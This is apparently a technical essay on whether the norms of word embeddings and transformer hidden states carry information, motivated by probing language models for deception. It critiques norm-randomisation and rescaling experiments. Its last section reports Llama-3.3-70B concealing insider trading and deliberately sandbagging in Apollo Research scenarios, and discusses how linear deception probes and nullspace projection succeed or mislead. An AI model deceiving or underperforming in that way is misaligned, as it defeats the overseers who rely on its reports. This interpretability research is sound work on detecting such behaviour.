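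Klubička and Kelleher also found information about the sentence's top-level structure in BERT's norm (0.509 after dimension randomisation), and information about that structure, the depth of the parse tree and which words the sentence contains in GloVe's norm. By their rule, BERT's norm should also count as containing information about sentence length, although they don't list it. The score for sentence length was 0.5047 ± 0.0008 after dimension randomisation, compared with 0.4997 ± 0.0008 when both the dimensions and the norm were randomised. A difference this small can pass the test because the intervals reflect only the variation among 50 runs on the same sentences.

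The bigram shift result is the most convincing. Swapping two words doesn't change a sentence's length or how common its words are, so neither is a likely explanation. GloVe serves as a check because averaging fixed word vectors discards word order, and it scored 0.502 on this task even with the original vectors. In BERT, sentences with swapped words have shorter vectors on average. Klubička and Kelleher suspect a link with attention, which earlier work found uses vector norms to limit the influence of common, uninformative words.

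### Two measurements of the same vector

Klubička and Kelleher describe the norm and the dimension values as separate containers, but the norm is computed from the dimensions. Any probe that has the original coordinates has the norm too, if it can square and add them. What the method separates is the norm from the orientation, and a label can depend on these in at least four ways:

| What the label depends on | Deceptive | Honest | AUROC, norm randomised | AUROC, dimensions randomised |
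|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orientation | (1, 0), (2, 0) | (0, 1), (0, 2) | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Norm | (2, 0), (0, 2) | (1, 0), (0, 1) | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Either one | (2, 0) | (0, 1) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| The combination | (2, 0), (0, 1) | (1, 0), (0, 2) | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A suitable nonlinear probe could score 1.0 on the original vectors in all four cases. An unchanged score after norm randomisation is consistent with both the first and third rows, so it can't show that the norm is uninformative. The orientation may supply the same information. In the last row, a vector of length 2 is deceptive if it lies along the first axis and honest if it lies along the second. Under the decision rule, the norm would appear uninformative, although the label cannot be recovered without it.

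The norm also depends on the choice of origin. Suppose hidden states have a single coordinate, which is 1 for deceptive answers and −1 for honest ones, so both have norm 1. Adding 2 to every vector gives 3 and 1, so the norm now separates them. A linear probe does equally well before and after, since it can adjust its constant term. Unlike rotating the axes, shifting the origin can therefore create or destroy information in the norm.

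This matters for BERT because its coordinates are not centred on zero. In the data for the ten tasks, the norms ranged from 7.2 to 13.3, and one coordinate reached −5.4. That coordinate must have supplied between a sixth and over half of its vector's squared length. It may belong to one of BERT's two outlier dimensions. A small shift in an outlier dimension would change the norm, and a researcher could mistake that change for a property of the whole vector.

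### How sensitive the test is

Klubička and Kelleher also measured the correlation between each label and the norm, which was −0.32 for bigram shift in BERT. One can use this correlation to estimate how well the norm alone should predict the label.

Suppose both labels are equally common and the norms for each follow a bell curve with the same standard deviation σ. If the two averages are d′σ apart, the total variance of the norm is σ² + (d′σ)²/4, and the label accounts for the second term. The squared correlation is the label's share of the variance:

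r² = (d′²/4) / (1 + d′²/4), which gives d′ = 2r / √(1 − r²).

Ignoring the sign, r = 0.32 gives a d′ of 0.68. The formula from earlier, AUROC = Φ(d′/√2), then gives 0.69. Klubička and Kelleher do not report this number, which is a calculation from their correlation, but it is far above the 0.556 that their probe achieved. The same calculation for other properties gives:

| | Correlation with norm | AUROC expected from norm | AUROC, dimensions randomised |
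|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, bigram shift | −0.32 | 0.69 | 0.556 |
| BERT, odd-man-out | −0.23 | 0.63 | 0.527 |
| BERT, object singular or plural | −0.06 | 0.53 | 0.500 |
| BERT, idioms | −0.18 | 0.60 | 0.499 |
| GloVe, idioms | −0.18 | 0.60 | 0.501 |

In the idiom data, 62% of the sentences are idiomatic, which changes the 2 in the formula to 2.06. If the norms don't follow bell curves, the expected scores could be somewhat different. For example, a few extreme norms could produce a correlation without improving the ranking much. But the probe scores lower than expected in every row.

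One possible reason is that the probe never receives the norm as an input and has to recover it from 768 noisy coordinates. Every noise vector is also unique, so the probe can fit the training labels by memorising noise and then do badly on the test set.

The norm should not have been hard to find in BERT's case. Klubička and Kelleher drew the random coordinates uniformly between BERT's lowest and highest values, −5.4 and 2.0. Because that range is centred on −1.7 rather than zero, the coordinates of each rescaled noise vector add up to about −17.5 times its norm, give or take 3%. A linear probe with equal weights could have estimated the norm well by adding the coordinates, so memorisation is the more likely problem.

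This insensitivity matters most for null results. In the idiom study, Klubička and colleagues expected the norm to carry some information, because an idiom fits its context unusually, much like an out-of-place word. Dimension randomisation reduced the score to chance for both BERT and GloVe. Yet the norm correlated with the label in both, and idiomatic sentences had slightly shorter vectors. Klubička and colleagues call the evidence conflicting and leave open whether the norm carries information about idioms. They suspect that the correlation was too weak for the method to detect, that averaging over words diluted the signal, or that the dataset caused the conflict.

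The calculation supports the first explanation. With fewer than 1,205 training sentences and 768 noisy inputs, a probe could easily miss a signal worth 0.60. But the correlation may not hold for idioms in general. It was computed over the whole dataset, while the probe was tested on expressions absent from its training data. If sentences containing "blow the whistle" happen to have short vectors and are mostly idiomatic, this will affect the correlation but not the probe's test score.

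The calculation also helps interpret the unchanged bigram shift score. If the norm provides evidence worth 0.69, independent of the evidence from the orientation, adding it should raise the score from 0.937 to about 0.946. The original vectors scored only 0.938. Either most of the norm's information is redundant, or the probe also failed to use the norm with the original coordinates.

A more direct test is to train a probe on the norm alone. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) compared linear probes trained on the original hidden states, on hidden states rescaled to length 1, and on the norm alone, for several concepts in Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. Rescaling barely reduced accuracy, and probes on the norm alone were close to chance for every dataset and model family. This was true even in Gemma, where norms vary much more than in the other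 models, so norms can vary a lot without being useful for predicting the concept.

A probe whose only input is the norm has no noise to memorise, so its null result is more persuasive than one from dimension randomisation. But a linear probe can only learn that a label becomes more or less likely as the norm increases. It could find nothing if deceptive answers had both the shortest and the longest vectors. Adding the squared norm as a second input would let the probe detect this pattern.

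Norms may indicate other things in current models. *The Tell-Tale Norm* (2026) proposes the L2 norm as a sign of which hidden states matter for reasoning, and finds that suppressing high-norm hidden states consistently harms performance. But suppressing a hidden state removes its orientation as well as its norm. The tokens with the largest norms can also include those with massive activations, whose removal would harm almost anything the model does.

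### Normalising instead of randomising

Rescaling every vector to length 1, known as normalisation, seems a simpler way to remove the norm. Klubička and Kelleher decided against it because it left label information in another norm. The L1 norm is the sum of the coordinates' absolute values. For bigram shift in BERT, the correlations between the label and the two norms were:

| | L1 norm | L2 norm |
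|---|---|---|
| Original vectors | −0.39 | −0.32 |
| After L2 normalisation | −0.44 | 0.00 |
| After L1 normalisation | 0.00 | 0.43 |
| After norm randomisation | −0.10 | 0.00 |

Removing one norm's correlation strengthened the other's, and in one case reversed its sign. This is to be expected if the orientation carries the label, though they found it surprising. The vectors (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) both have an L2 norm of 1 and differ only in orientation, but their L1 norms are 1 and 1.4. Once the L2 norm is fixed, the L1 norm measures how evenly the vector's length is spread over its coordinates. For a vector with an L2 norm of 1 in 768 dimensions, it can range from 1, when one coordinate has all the length, to 27.7, when all have equal shares.

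After L2 normalisation, the L1 norm equals the original L1 norm divided by the original L2 norm. After L1 normalisation, the L2 norm equals the reciprocal of that ratio, which explains why the correlations are nearly equal in size but opposite in sign. In sentences with swapped words, BERT's vectors are therefore shorter and concentrated in fewer coordinates.

Norm randomisation also preserves this information. It multiplies the L1 norm by a random number, which weakens the correlation to −0.10, but dividing the L1 norm by the new L2 norm recovers the original ratio exactly. The noise therefore obscures the part of the information that belongs to the orientation without removing it, as expected of a method meant to leave the orientation alone. Klubička and Kelleher instead interpret the weak correlations as a sign that the noise removes the information in both norms.

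Normalisation is the better way to test whether a probe needs the L2 norm. It removes the norm's information completely and adds no noise, so any drop in a well-trained probe's score is easier to attribute to the norm. Randomising the norm tends to make norms vary more than usual, because it samples them uniformly between the smallest and largest norms in the data. Researchers can use dimension randomisation to test what information the norm contains by itself, but training a probe on the norm alone tests this with less noise.

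### Hypernyms and word frequency

The largest norm effect comes from the hypernym task, in which the probe picks the more general of two words. The deletion results covered vectors trained on ordinary text, but Klubička and Kelleher also tested vectors trained on artificial text, which a program generated by moving at random through the WordNet hierarchy and recording the words it passed. They expected the norm to matter more for these vectors, because a word's depth in the hierarchy could correspond to its vector's distance from zero.

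| | Original | Norm randomised | Dimensions randomised | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, WordNet | 0.882 | 0.844 | 0.662 | 0.501 |
| GloVe, ordinary text | 0.933 | 0.911 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| word2vec, WordNet | 0.926 | 0.907 | 0.529 | 0.500 |
| word2vec, ordinary text | 0.916 | 0.906 | 0.504 | 0.500 |

With GloVe vectors trained on WordNet, the norms alone gave an AUROC of 0.662. The median norm was 2.67 for general words and 2.03 for specific words. With GloVe vectors trained on ordinary text, the medians differed by only 0.02. Whether GloVe norms were informative therefore depended on the training text.

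Klubička and Kelleher argue that the WordNet GloVe norm contains information "not at all available in the dimensions", because randomising the norm lowered the score further (to 0.844) than deleting half of each word's dimensions (to 0.873). This comparison doesn't establish the claim, because a vector's length can be partly inferred from half its dimensions, so deletion removes only some of the norm's information. Randomisation also does harm unrelated to the information in the norm. For GloVe vectors trained on ordinary text, it lowered the score by 0.022, although the norm alone was useless. If the same harm occurred with the WordNet vectors, it would account for more than half of their drop of 0.039. Normalising the vectors would show how much the norm adds.

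Klubička and Kelleher suspect that word frequency explains why the WordNet norms are informative. A random path through a hierarchy often passes through the general words that connect its branches, so those words appear more often in the artificial text. Good experimental evidence shows that frequency can affect vector length. Wilson and Schakel (2015), in *Controlled Experiments for Word Embeddings*, took 482 million words of Wikipedia text and replaced each occurrence of a chosen word, such as "cat", with one of several made-up variants. Each variant was about half as common as the one before, but all appeared in the same contexts. After training word2vec on this text, they found that a variant's vector length increased roughly linearly with its frequency.

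In a second experiment, they kept the frequency fixed and placed some of the variants at random points in the text. The more random the contexts, the shorter the vector. Their earlier paper, *Measuring Word Significance using Distributed Representations of Words* (2015), has a natural example. Among the names of the months, "May" is by far the most frequent but has the shortest vector, presumably because it is also a verb. During training, each context pulls the vector in its own direction, and pulls in different directions partly cancel.

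Frequency and variety of context can therefore push the norm in opposite directions, and the text decides which one wins. In ordinary text, general words tend to have shorter vectors than specific ones. Oyama, Yokoi and Shimodaira (2022), in *Norm of Word Embedding Encodes Information Gain*, explain this with a measure of how much a word narrows down its neighbours:

KL(w) = Σ p(w′|w) log [p(w′|w) / p(w′)],

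where p(w′) is how common the word w′ is overall, p(w′|w) is how common it is near w, and the sum runs over all words w′. For "the" the value is 0.04, because almost anything can appear near it. For "dicrostonyx", a genus of lemmings, it is 10.3. They show that for word2vec vectors trained by the skip-gram method, the squared norm is approximately 2 × KL(w) after centring the vectors and rescaling their axes. Even without this adjustment, KL(w) and the squared norm had a close linear relationship (R² = 0.83 for common words).

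They then tested whether the norm could identify the more general word in a pair, by guessing that it was the one with the shorter vector. Accuracy was 94% when the general word was also the more frequent one, but 25% when it was the rarer one, so the norm mostly reflected frequency. After they subtracted an estimate of the frequency effect, the accuracies were 76% and 62%. The norm does seem to carry some information about generality, but ignoring frequency would have given a wrong estimate of how much.

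The theory extends to the final layer of language models, where it relates a hidden state's norm to how far the model's next-word prediction departs from a typical one. Oyama and colleagues found that this relationship held approximately in RoBERTa and Llama 2 when they measured the norm from a reference hidden state rather than from zero. If honest and deceptive answers had different norms, one explanation to rule out would be that the model predicts the next word more confidently for one kind of answer than for the other.

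Controlling the norm doesn't remove information about word frequency from a vector's direction. Wilson and Schakel found that a word vector's direction also changes smoothly with frequency, even when the contexts stay the same. A probe that scores well on normalised vectors may therefore still be using frequency.

### Sentence length and averaging

GloVe only represents single words, so the information about sentence length in the norm must appear when researchers average the word vectors. Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016) came across this effect in *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*. Their classifier sorted averaged word2vec vectors into eight length groups with 45% to 65% accuracy, compared with 20% for always choosing the largest group. Replacing every word with a random one reduced the accuracy only slightly, so the choice of words was not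 the main source of the information. They found that the norm of the average falls as sentences get longer.

If word vectors have length 10 and point in unrelated directions, they partly cancel when averaged, and the mean of n vectors has a length of about 10/√n. That is 5 for four words and 2.5 for sixteen. If all the words also share a component of length 8, at right angles to the rest, averaging leaves that component unchanged, and the lengths become 9.4 and 8.4. The norm still falls as sentences get longer, but much less. This may be why sentence length has a correlation of −0.38 with the norm in GloVe and only −0.10 in BERT, whose values are not centred on zero.

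Averaging also turns the vectors of longer sentences towards the common component, so sentence length affects their direction as well as their norm. After Klubička and Kelleher randomised the norms of GloVe's averaged vectors, a probe could still predict sentence length with an AUROC of 0.938. Other properties could appear in the norm because they vary with sentence length. Length alone doesn't explain the correlation of +0.19 between GloVe's norm and parse tree depth, though, because one would expect a negative correlation if deeper trees mattered only because they belong to longer sentences.

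Randomising the norm after averaging word vectors doesn't remove the information that was in the norms of the individual words. *Word Rotator's Distance* (2020) shows that a word vector's norm acts as its weight in a sum, so the norms affect the direction of the average. For example, (2, 0) and (0, 1) average to (1, 0.5), but if their norms are swapped, giving (1, 0) and (0, 2), they average to (0.5, 1). To remove this information, a researcher would have to normalise each word's vector before averaging.

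In larger models, averaging hidden states over tokens could make the norm mostly a measure of prompt length. LLaMA2-7B has a massive activation of about 2,557 at the first token in some layers, which contributes about 128 to an average over 20 tokens but only 64 to an average over 40. If instructions to lie were longer than instructions to be honest, the norm of the averaged hidden state would separate the two even if it carried no information about deception. Using the hidden state of a single token avoids this problem if the token is at the same position in both prompts. Matching the prompts for length and word frequency would remove the other obvious confounds, and a probe trained only on those two quantities would show whether any remained.

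## Changing the norm while the model runs

Rescaling a hidden state during the forward pass tests whether the model's behaviour depends on the state's norm, whereas randomising the norms of stored vectors tests whether a retrained probe's accuracy depends on them. The rescaling test is harder to interpret because most current transformers discard the norm whenever a module takes the hidden state as input.

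### LayerNorm and RMSNorm

Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, introduced the method now called LayerNorm. Applied to a hidden state with d coordinates, it computes

LayerNorm(h)ᵢ = gᵢ(hᵢ − μ)/σ + bᵢ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of that hidden state's own coordinates. The model learns a gain gᵢ and a bias bᵢ for each coordinate. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, proposed a simpler version, RMSNorm, which doesn't subtract the mean:

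RMSNorm(h)ᵢ = gᵢhᵢ / RMS(h), where RMS(h) = √((h₁² + … + h_d²)/d) = ‖h‖/√d.

Zhang and Sennrich suspected that LayerNorm works because it removes differences in scale, and that centring the coordinates is unnecessary. In their experiments, RMSNorm, which omits the centring, performed about as well as LayerNorm and reduced running time by 7% to 64%. Llama, Qwen and Gemma models use RMSNorm, while the Pythia models discussed below use LayerNorm.

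LayerNorm and RMSNorm each give the same output for h and 2h. Doubling h also doubles μ, σ and RMS(h), so the factor of 2 cancels, as would any other positive factor. With gains of 1 and biases of 0, RMSNorm turns both (3, 4) and (6, 8) into (0.85, 1.13), and LayerNorm turns both into (−1, 1).

In practice the cancellation is slightly inexact because implementations such as the one in *Activation-Space Uncertainty Quantification for Pretrained Networks* (2026) add a small constant under the square root to avoid dividing by zero. For a hidden state with norm 20 and 1,024 dimensions, a constant of 10⁻⁶ changes the output by about one part in a million.

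### What rescaling changes

In a pre-norm transformer, each module reads a normalised copy of the residual stream and adds its output to the original, unnormalised stream. If F stands for everything a block computes, then

h_new = h + F(Norm(h)).

Multiplying h by a positive number c before the block gives

ch + F(Norm(ch)) = ch + F(Norm(h)) = c[h + F(Norm(h))/c].

The block receives the same input as before and produces the same output. But the output is now added to a vector of a different length, so it turns the total by a different amount. For h = (3, 4) and a block output of (4, −3), the results are:

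| h multiplied by | h becomes | Sum with (4, −3) | Angle between h and the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (1.5, 2) | (5.5, −1) | 63° |
| 1 | (3, 4) | (7, 1) | 45° |
| 2 | (6, 8) | (10, 5) | 27° |

The next block reads only the direction of the sum, so the rescaling first makes a difference here. The factor c then carries through the rest of the network. If the model also normalises before its output layer, doubling the hidden states once has the same effect on the prediction as halving everything the later blocks write. Rescaling changes the balance between what earlier layers have written and what later layers add. Rotating h, by contrast, already changes the input to the first block after the intervention.

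This derivation does not apply to BERT, which normalises after each addition. A module in BERT receives the hidden state without normalising it again, so rescaling that state would change the module's input directly.

### How norms grow across layers

A hidden state's typical norm depends heavily on the layer. Heimersheim and Turner (2023), in *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*, measured it in several models. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, it grew by about 4.5% per layer between layers 5 and 41, or nearly fivefold in total. The first token's norm was much larger and followed a different curve.

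Heimersheim and Turner's preferred explanation relies on normalisation. To delete an old feature, a layer would have to subtract it at the right size, but normalisation removes information about that size from the layer's input. If each layer instead writes slightly larger updates than the one before, old features shrink relative to new ones without being subtracted. Heimersheim and Turner also fed the MLPs random inputs of a fixed size. Between layers 30 and 43, the outputs grew with depth at about the same rate as they do on real inputs, which suggests that at least some of the growth is built into the weights. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* reports that the matrices that write to the residual stream grow with depth, while those that read from it do not.

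*Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) supports this with a simple calculation. If each of L layers adds an unrelated vector of length 1, the sum has a length of about √L. After 25 layers, that length is about 5, so another vector of length 1 would turn the sum by only 11°. The next layer would have to write a vector of length 5 to have as much influence as everything written before it. The paper suggests that the gains in the normalisation steps may produce these larger outputs.

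Growth is common, but norms fell in some models from EleutherAI, the group that also created Pythia. Heimersheim and Turner suggest that those models may predict the scale well enough to cancel old features. Growth also depends on where the model applies normalisation. According to *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025), pre-norm hidden states can in theory grow without bound, but they grow at most linearly if the model also normalises each module's output.

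*LayerRoPE* (2026) reports that the norm grows by orders of magnitude across the layers of 16 models from nine families, and interprets this growth as a signal of depth that the layers can use. If that is right, the norm carries information about the layer rather than the text.

The effect of a given rescaling also depends on how much the remaining layers add to the residual stream. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) found that in Llama 3.1 70B, each layer's contribution relative to the residual stream drops sharply near the middle and stays small until the last few layers. Halving or doubling the norm should therefore matter less in these low-contribution layers than in the first half of the model.

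*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) found that norms within one layer cluster tightly in seven models, and that their relative spread shrinks roughly as 1/√d. Hidden states in the same layer of these models must therefore differ mostly in direction.

### Rotations and rescalings of equal size

To compare the importance of direction and norm, one could rotate some hidden states, rescale others, and see which does more harm. But a rotation of 90° is a much larger change than a rescaling of 1%. Vardhan and Teja dealt with this by moving each hidden state the same distance δ either way. The required scaling factor α and rotation angle θ are

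α = 1 ± δ/‖h‖ and θ = arccos(1 − δ²/(2‖h‖²)).

For a norm of 20 and a displacement of 5, the factor is 0.75 or 1.25 and the angle is 14.4°. The sign in the first formula and the direction of the rotation were random.

Their main experiments used Pythia-410M, which has 24 layers and 1,024 dimensions, with typical norms of 15 to 25 in the layers they edited. They applied the changes to every token at each of layers 8 to 15, and repeated everything with five random seeds. They measured the loss at predicting the next token in 281 sentences from Wikipedia, which was 4.107 without any edit. They also tested grammatical agreement on 200 pairs of sentences like "The dogs run" and "The dogs runs", where the model should give the correct sentence the higher probability. It did so for 89.5% of the pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

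| Displacement | Loss increase, rescaled | Loss increase, rotated | Agreement, rescaled | Agreement, rotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.368 | – | – |
| 2 | 0.042 | 0.983 | – | – |
| 5 | 0.700 | 3.757 | 69.1% | 87.9% |
| 10 | 3.262 | 7.061 | 56.0% | 77.1% |
| 15 | 4.600 | 7.718 | 53.5% | 67.4% |
| 20 | 5.433 | 7.750 | – | – |

At a displacement of 1, rotation raised the loss 42.9 times as much as rescaling did (calculated before rounding). At a displacement of 5, however, rescaling lowered performance on agreement by 20.4 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for rotation.

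Vardhan and Teja call this a double dissociation, a term from neuropsychology for two kinds of damage that each impair a different ability. They conclude that direction mainly controls which tokens attend to which, while the norm adjusts how intensely the model processes fine points of syntax.

### Whether direction and norm have separate roles

The difference in loss is largely what we would expect from normalisation. If the norm is 20, changing it by 1 changes the relative weight of the later layers' outputs by about 5% but doesn't affect the next block's normalised input. A rotation that moves the vector the same distance changes that input immediately. The ratio of 42.9 confirms that the model is insensitive to small changes of scale, but it doesn't measure how much information the norm contains.

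The displacements are also equal only at the first edited layer. With a displacement of 5, the distances from the unedited hidden states were:

| After layer | Rescaled | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 9 | 5.8 | 8.2 |
| 12 | 9.7 | 23.1 |
| 15 | 12.7 | 35.9 |
| 23 | 38.9 | 123.8 |

Some of this growth comes from editing eight layers in a row. Eight unrelated steps of length 5 add up to about 5 × √8 = 14 even if the model doesn't respond to them. The rescalings reached a similar size, 12.7, by layer 15, so the later layers seem to have added little to them. The rotations reached 35.9, so the model must have amplified them. After layer 15, when the edits stopped, both disturbances roughly tripled. Rotation and rescaling thus differ mostly in how much the edited layers amplify them. Vardhan and Teja acknowledge that the unequal growth contributes to the difference in loss, but also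 interpret it as evidence that the network treats the two kinds of error differently.

The agreement result is more surprising, because the model still chooses the right verb 87.9% of the time after a rotation of 5 raises the loss from 4.1 to 7.9. That increase means the typical probability of the correct next token falls from about 1 in 61 to about 1 in 2,600.

Part of the explanation must be that loss depends on the probability of each token, while the agreement test depends only on which of two sentences is more probable. Suppose the correct sentence has a log-probability of −30 and the incorrect one −33. If a rotation lowers both by 30, the correct sentence is still more probable. The two drops should be similar because the sentences in a pair share almost all their words, and in 1,024 dimensions one random rotation is likely to do about as much damage as another.

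The same reasoning suggests why rescaling could do worse. Shrinking a hidden state gives the later layers more weight, and enlarging it gives them less, so the two probably do different amounts of damage. If the sentences in a pair received different random sequences of shrinking and enlarging, one might lose 10 and the other 1, which would outweigh a gap of 3. The model would then fail the test even though nothing specific to syntax had been damaged. Using the same sequence of factors for both sentences, and reporting shrinking and enlarging separately, would test this explanation. Measuring loss and ranking on the same sentences would also help.

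Some of the largest displacements may have reversed a vector's direction instead of only rescaling it. If a vector has norm 15, adding 20 to the norm scales the vector by 2.33, while subtracting 20 scales it by −0.33, which reverses it. Smaller displacements can also do this because the edits accumulate. For example, two successive reductions of 10 take a vector of norm 20 to zero, apart from whatever the block in between adds.

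The ceiling in the loss from rotation also needs a different explanation from the one Vardhan and Teja suggest, which is that the model can't do worse than random predictions. At a rotation of 10, the model already does worse than that. Its loss is 11.2, while a model that gave equal probability to each of Pythia's roughly 50,000 tokens would have a loss of about 10.8.

To explain the link with syntax, they measured how a token's norm relates to its depth in the sentence's parse tree. The correlation was 0.142, so depth accounts for about 2% of the variation in the norm. Rescaling reduced the correlation to 0.036, and rotation reduced it only to 0.126. We would expect the same pattern for any property that correlates with the norm, since rescaling randomises the norm and rotation preserves it. The result is therefore little evidence that the model uses the norm to track depth.

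Vardhan and Teja also used probes and found little information about syntax in the norm. At layers 8 and 12, a probe given only the norm identified a word's part of speech about 19% to 20% of the time, compared with 16.7% for guessing. A probe given only the direction was right about 82% of the time. They infer that direction encodes the categories and that the norm controls how the model uses them. But a change in the relative weight of later layers could harm agreement even if the norm has no such role.

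With only 200 pairs and five seeds, each percentage is uncertain by a few points, which is too little to explain the 18.8-point gap at a displacement of 5. The more serious limitation is that all the pairs test subject–verb agreement, so we don't know whether the result extends to other kinds of syntax.

### The repair experiments

Vardhan and Teja also tried to trace how the damage spreads. They ran the model on a sentence without editing it and saved the outputs of its attention modules. Then they ran it again with the edits and substituted the saved outputs. In a second experiment, they did the same with the LayerNorm outputs in layers 8 to 15. With a displacement of 5, the share of the added loss that each repair recovered was:

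| | Attention outputs restored | LayerNorm outputs restored |
|---|---|---|
| Rotated | 28.4% | 13.7% |
| Rescaled | 15.2% | 29.9% |

They take this as evidence that rotations and rescalings do harm through partly separate pathways, rotations through attention and rescalings through LayerNorm. Most of the damage remained in every case, and they suggest that it flows through the MLPs and the residual stream.

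In a pre-norm model, the attention modules read only LayerNorm outputs, so the pathways cannot be separate in the way this suggests. Restoring those outputs in a layer restores both its attention output and its MLP output. The LayerNorm repair should therefore recover at least as much as the attention repair, but for rotations it recovered only half as much. The attention repair may have covered more layers, or the restored MLP outputs may have done harm if the MLPs had been partly compensating for the rotation. The two experiments also started from slightly different losses, about 4.11 and 4.21, which makes the percentages harder to compare.

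The percentages also don't show how large the effects were. Restoring the LayerNorm outputs lowered the loss by 0.49 for rotations and 0.20 for rescalings. Both repairs helped rotated models more in absolute terms.

### Results in other models

In Pythia-1.4B, rotation raised the loss 56.8 times as much as rescaling at a displacement of 2, compared with 23.2 times in the 410M model. Vardhan and Teja suggest that direction may matter more in larger models. But the 1.4B model's ratios at displacements of 5 and 10 (24.4 and 6.0) are close to the 410M model's ratios at 2 and 5 (23.2 and 5.4). One would see this pattern if the larger model simply had hidden states about twice as long, which would make each displacement a smaller relative change.

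OPT-1.3B, another model with LayerNorm, had a ratio of 32.7 at a displacement of 2. However, restoring its attention outputs recovered more of the damage from rescaling (34.4%) than from rotation (27.0%), the reverse of the Pythia result.

In TinyLlama-1.1B, which uses RMSNorm, even the loss result reversed. At small displacements, rescaling did about five times as much damage as rotation. Vardhan and Teja suspect that the type of normalisation explains this, and stress that their findings don't apply to transformers in general.

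RMSNorm and LayerNorm both ignore scale, so it isn't obvious why the type of normalisation would matter. A difference in hidden-state norms could be responsible instead. *Entropy and Attention Dynamics in Small Language Models* (2026) found that norms depend on the architecture and can't be compared directly across models, with a LLaMA model at the low end and Gemma at the high end. If TinyLlama's hidden states had a norm of 1.5, a displacement of 2 would reverse every vector it was meant to shrink, while a rotation of the same size would turn a vector by 84°. Setting the displacement to a fixed share of each vector's norm would help decide between the two explanations. No one seems to have independently replicated any of these results.

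### Rescaling in steering and reasoning experiments

*A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* changed the norm in seven models that use RMSNorm. The aim was to steer the models towards concepts such as truthfulness or positive sentiment. The method replaces a hidden state of norm r with

βr(γs + √(1 − γ²) v),

where s is the concept's direction and v is the direction of the rest of the hidden state, both of length 1. The number γ sets how closely the result points towards the concept, and β changes only its length. The researchers applied this at every token, at a single layer three quarters of the way through the model.

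With strong steering (γ = 0.7), raising β from 1 to 1.2 reduced perplexity on unrelated text by a factor of about 1.8, while the measures of the concept stayed within about 2.5 percentage points. The norm therefore affected how well the model predicted text but had little effect on how strongly it expressed the concept.

The researchers suggest that a longer vector has more capacity for other information. This is hard to reconcile with normalisation, because the next block receives the same input whatever β is. Another explanation, based on the derivation above, is that a longer hidden state reduces the influence of later blocks' outputs, which may be disruptive because strong steering produces an unusual direction.

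*The Tell-Tale Norm* made much larger changes to Qwen3-14B. In the last quarter of the layers, it multiplied hidden states with unusually high norms by 0.1. This harmed reasoning much more than doing the same to an equal share of randomly chosen hidden states. The edit itself preserves the hidden state's direction, but the next blocks can quickly overwrite it. If a block adds a vector of length 10 at right angles to a hidden state of length 100, the hidden state turns by about 6°. If the hidden state has first been shrunk to length 10, the same vector turns it by 45°.

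The random comparison shows that the tokens with high norms matter more than average, but their norms may not be the reason, since these tokens also differ in content. Many were words such as "if" and "but" that structure an argument. A better comparison would shrink tokens of the same kind that have ordinary norms.

The study also reports correlations of 0.84 to 0.88 between the norm and the activity of reasoning features from sparse autoencoders. These correlations are across layers, and norms usually grow with depth, so any feature that is more active in late layers would correlate with the norm. A comparison at a fixed layer is more informative. At layer 34 of Qwen3-8B, norms were consistently higher when the model reasoned step by step than when it answered directly.

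### Why harm from rescaling does not locate a concept

Suppose every hidden state entering a block has a norm of exactly 5, so the norm can't carry information. Suppose also that the model answers honestly if the second coordinate is positive after the block adds its output. With h = (3, 4) and an output of (4, −3), the sum is (7, 1) and the answer is honest. If a researcher halves h first, the sum becomes (5.5, −1) and the answer is deceptive. Rescaling changed the model's honesty even though the norm stored no information about it.

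As with outlier dimensions, the remedy is to substitute an average. A researcher can set each hidden state's norm to the average for its layer and token position, which removes differences between inputs while keeping the usual scale. The first token needs its own average because of its massive activations. In the example, this substitution changes nothing.

If this edit did make a model more or less honest, the next step would be to swap norms between matched prompts, giving the hidden state for an honest answer the norm of its deceptive counterpart and vice versa. If the norm encodes deception, each swap should shift the answer in a predictable direction.

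## How many dimensions and directions carry deception

In Apollo Research's scenarios, Llama-3.3-70B sometimes concealed insider trading and sometimes deliberately did badly on a test (sandbagging). A linear probe detected the deception with AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999. Because a linear probe uses a single direction, one direction was enough to separate most of the deceptive answers from the honest ones. But that direction can draw on all 8,192 dimensions of the hidden state, and other directions may carry the same information.

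Several later studies looked at how widely models spread information about deception. They removed directions or kept a few principal components instead of deleting individual dimensions, so their counts are not counts of coordinates.

### Counting directions by removing them

In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) asked six models to write a persuasive argument for one of two answers to a question. They labelled an argument deceptive if it defended the wrong answer. They used the same prompt template for both kinds of argument, so a probe could not tell them apart by detecting an instruction to lie. Four of the models were from the Qwen 2.5 family, and the other two were Qwen models that DeepSeek had adapted for reasoning.

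Linear probes for deception on the last token's hidden state did little better than chance for the 1.5-billion-parameter models. They reached about 80% accuracy for Qwen 7B and 14B and over 90% for DeepSeek 7B. Boxo and colleagues then applied iterative nullspace projection, which repeatedly trains a probe and removes the direction it uses. Accuracy fell to chance after about 20 rounds for Qwen 3B and nearly 100 for DeepSeek 7B and Qwen 14B. They interpret the number of rounds as the number of directions that encode deception.

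The count isn't the minimum number of directions that must be removed. Removing only the direction between the two class averages could work about as well, as in the gender experiments.

A count can also be large because each probe only approximates the right direction, which is likely when there are many dimensions and few examples. Suppose deception has one direction, and each round trains a new probe on new examples. If the probe's weights have a cosine of 0.3 with whatever remains of that direction, each removal multiplies the remaining difference between the class averages by √(1 − 0.3²), or about 0.95. If the noise is also equal in all directions, accuracy takes about 40 rounds to fall to 55% when the first probe scores 80%, 24 rounds when it scores 65%, and 49 when it scores 90%. The count rises with the first probe's accuracy even though there is only one direction. This could explain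 some of the increase from 20 to nearly 100, since the probes for the larger models started from higher scores.

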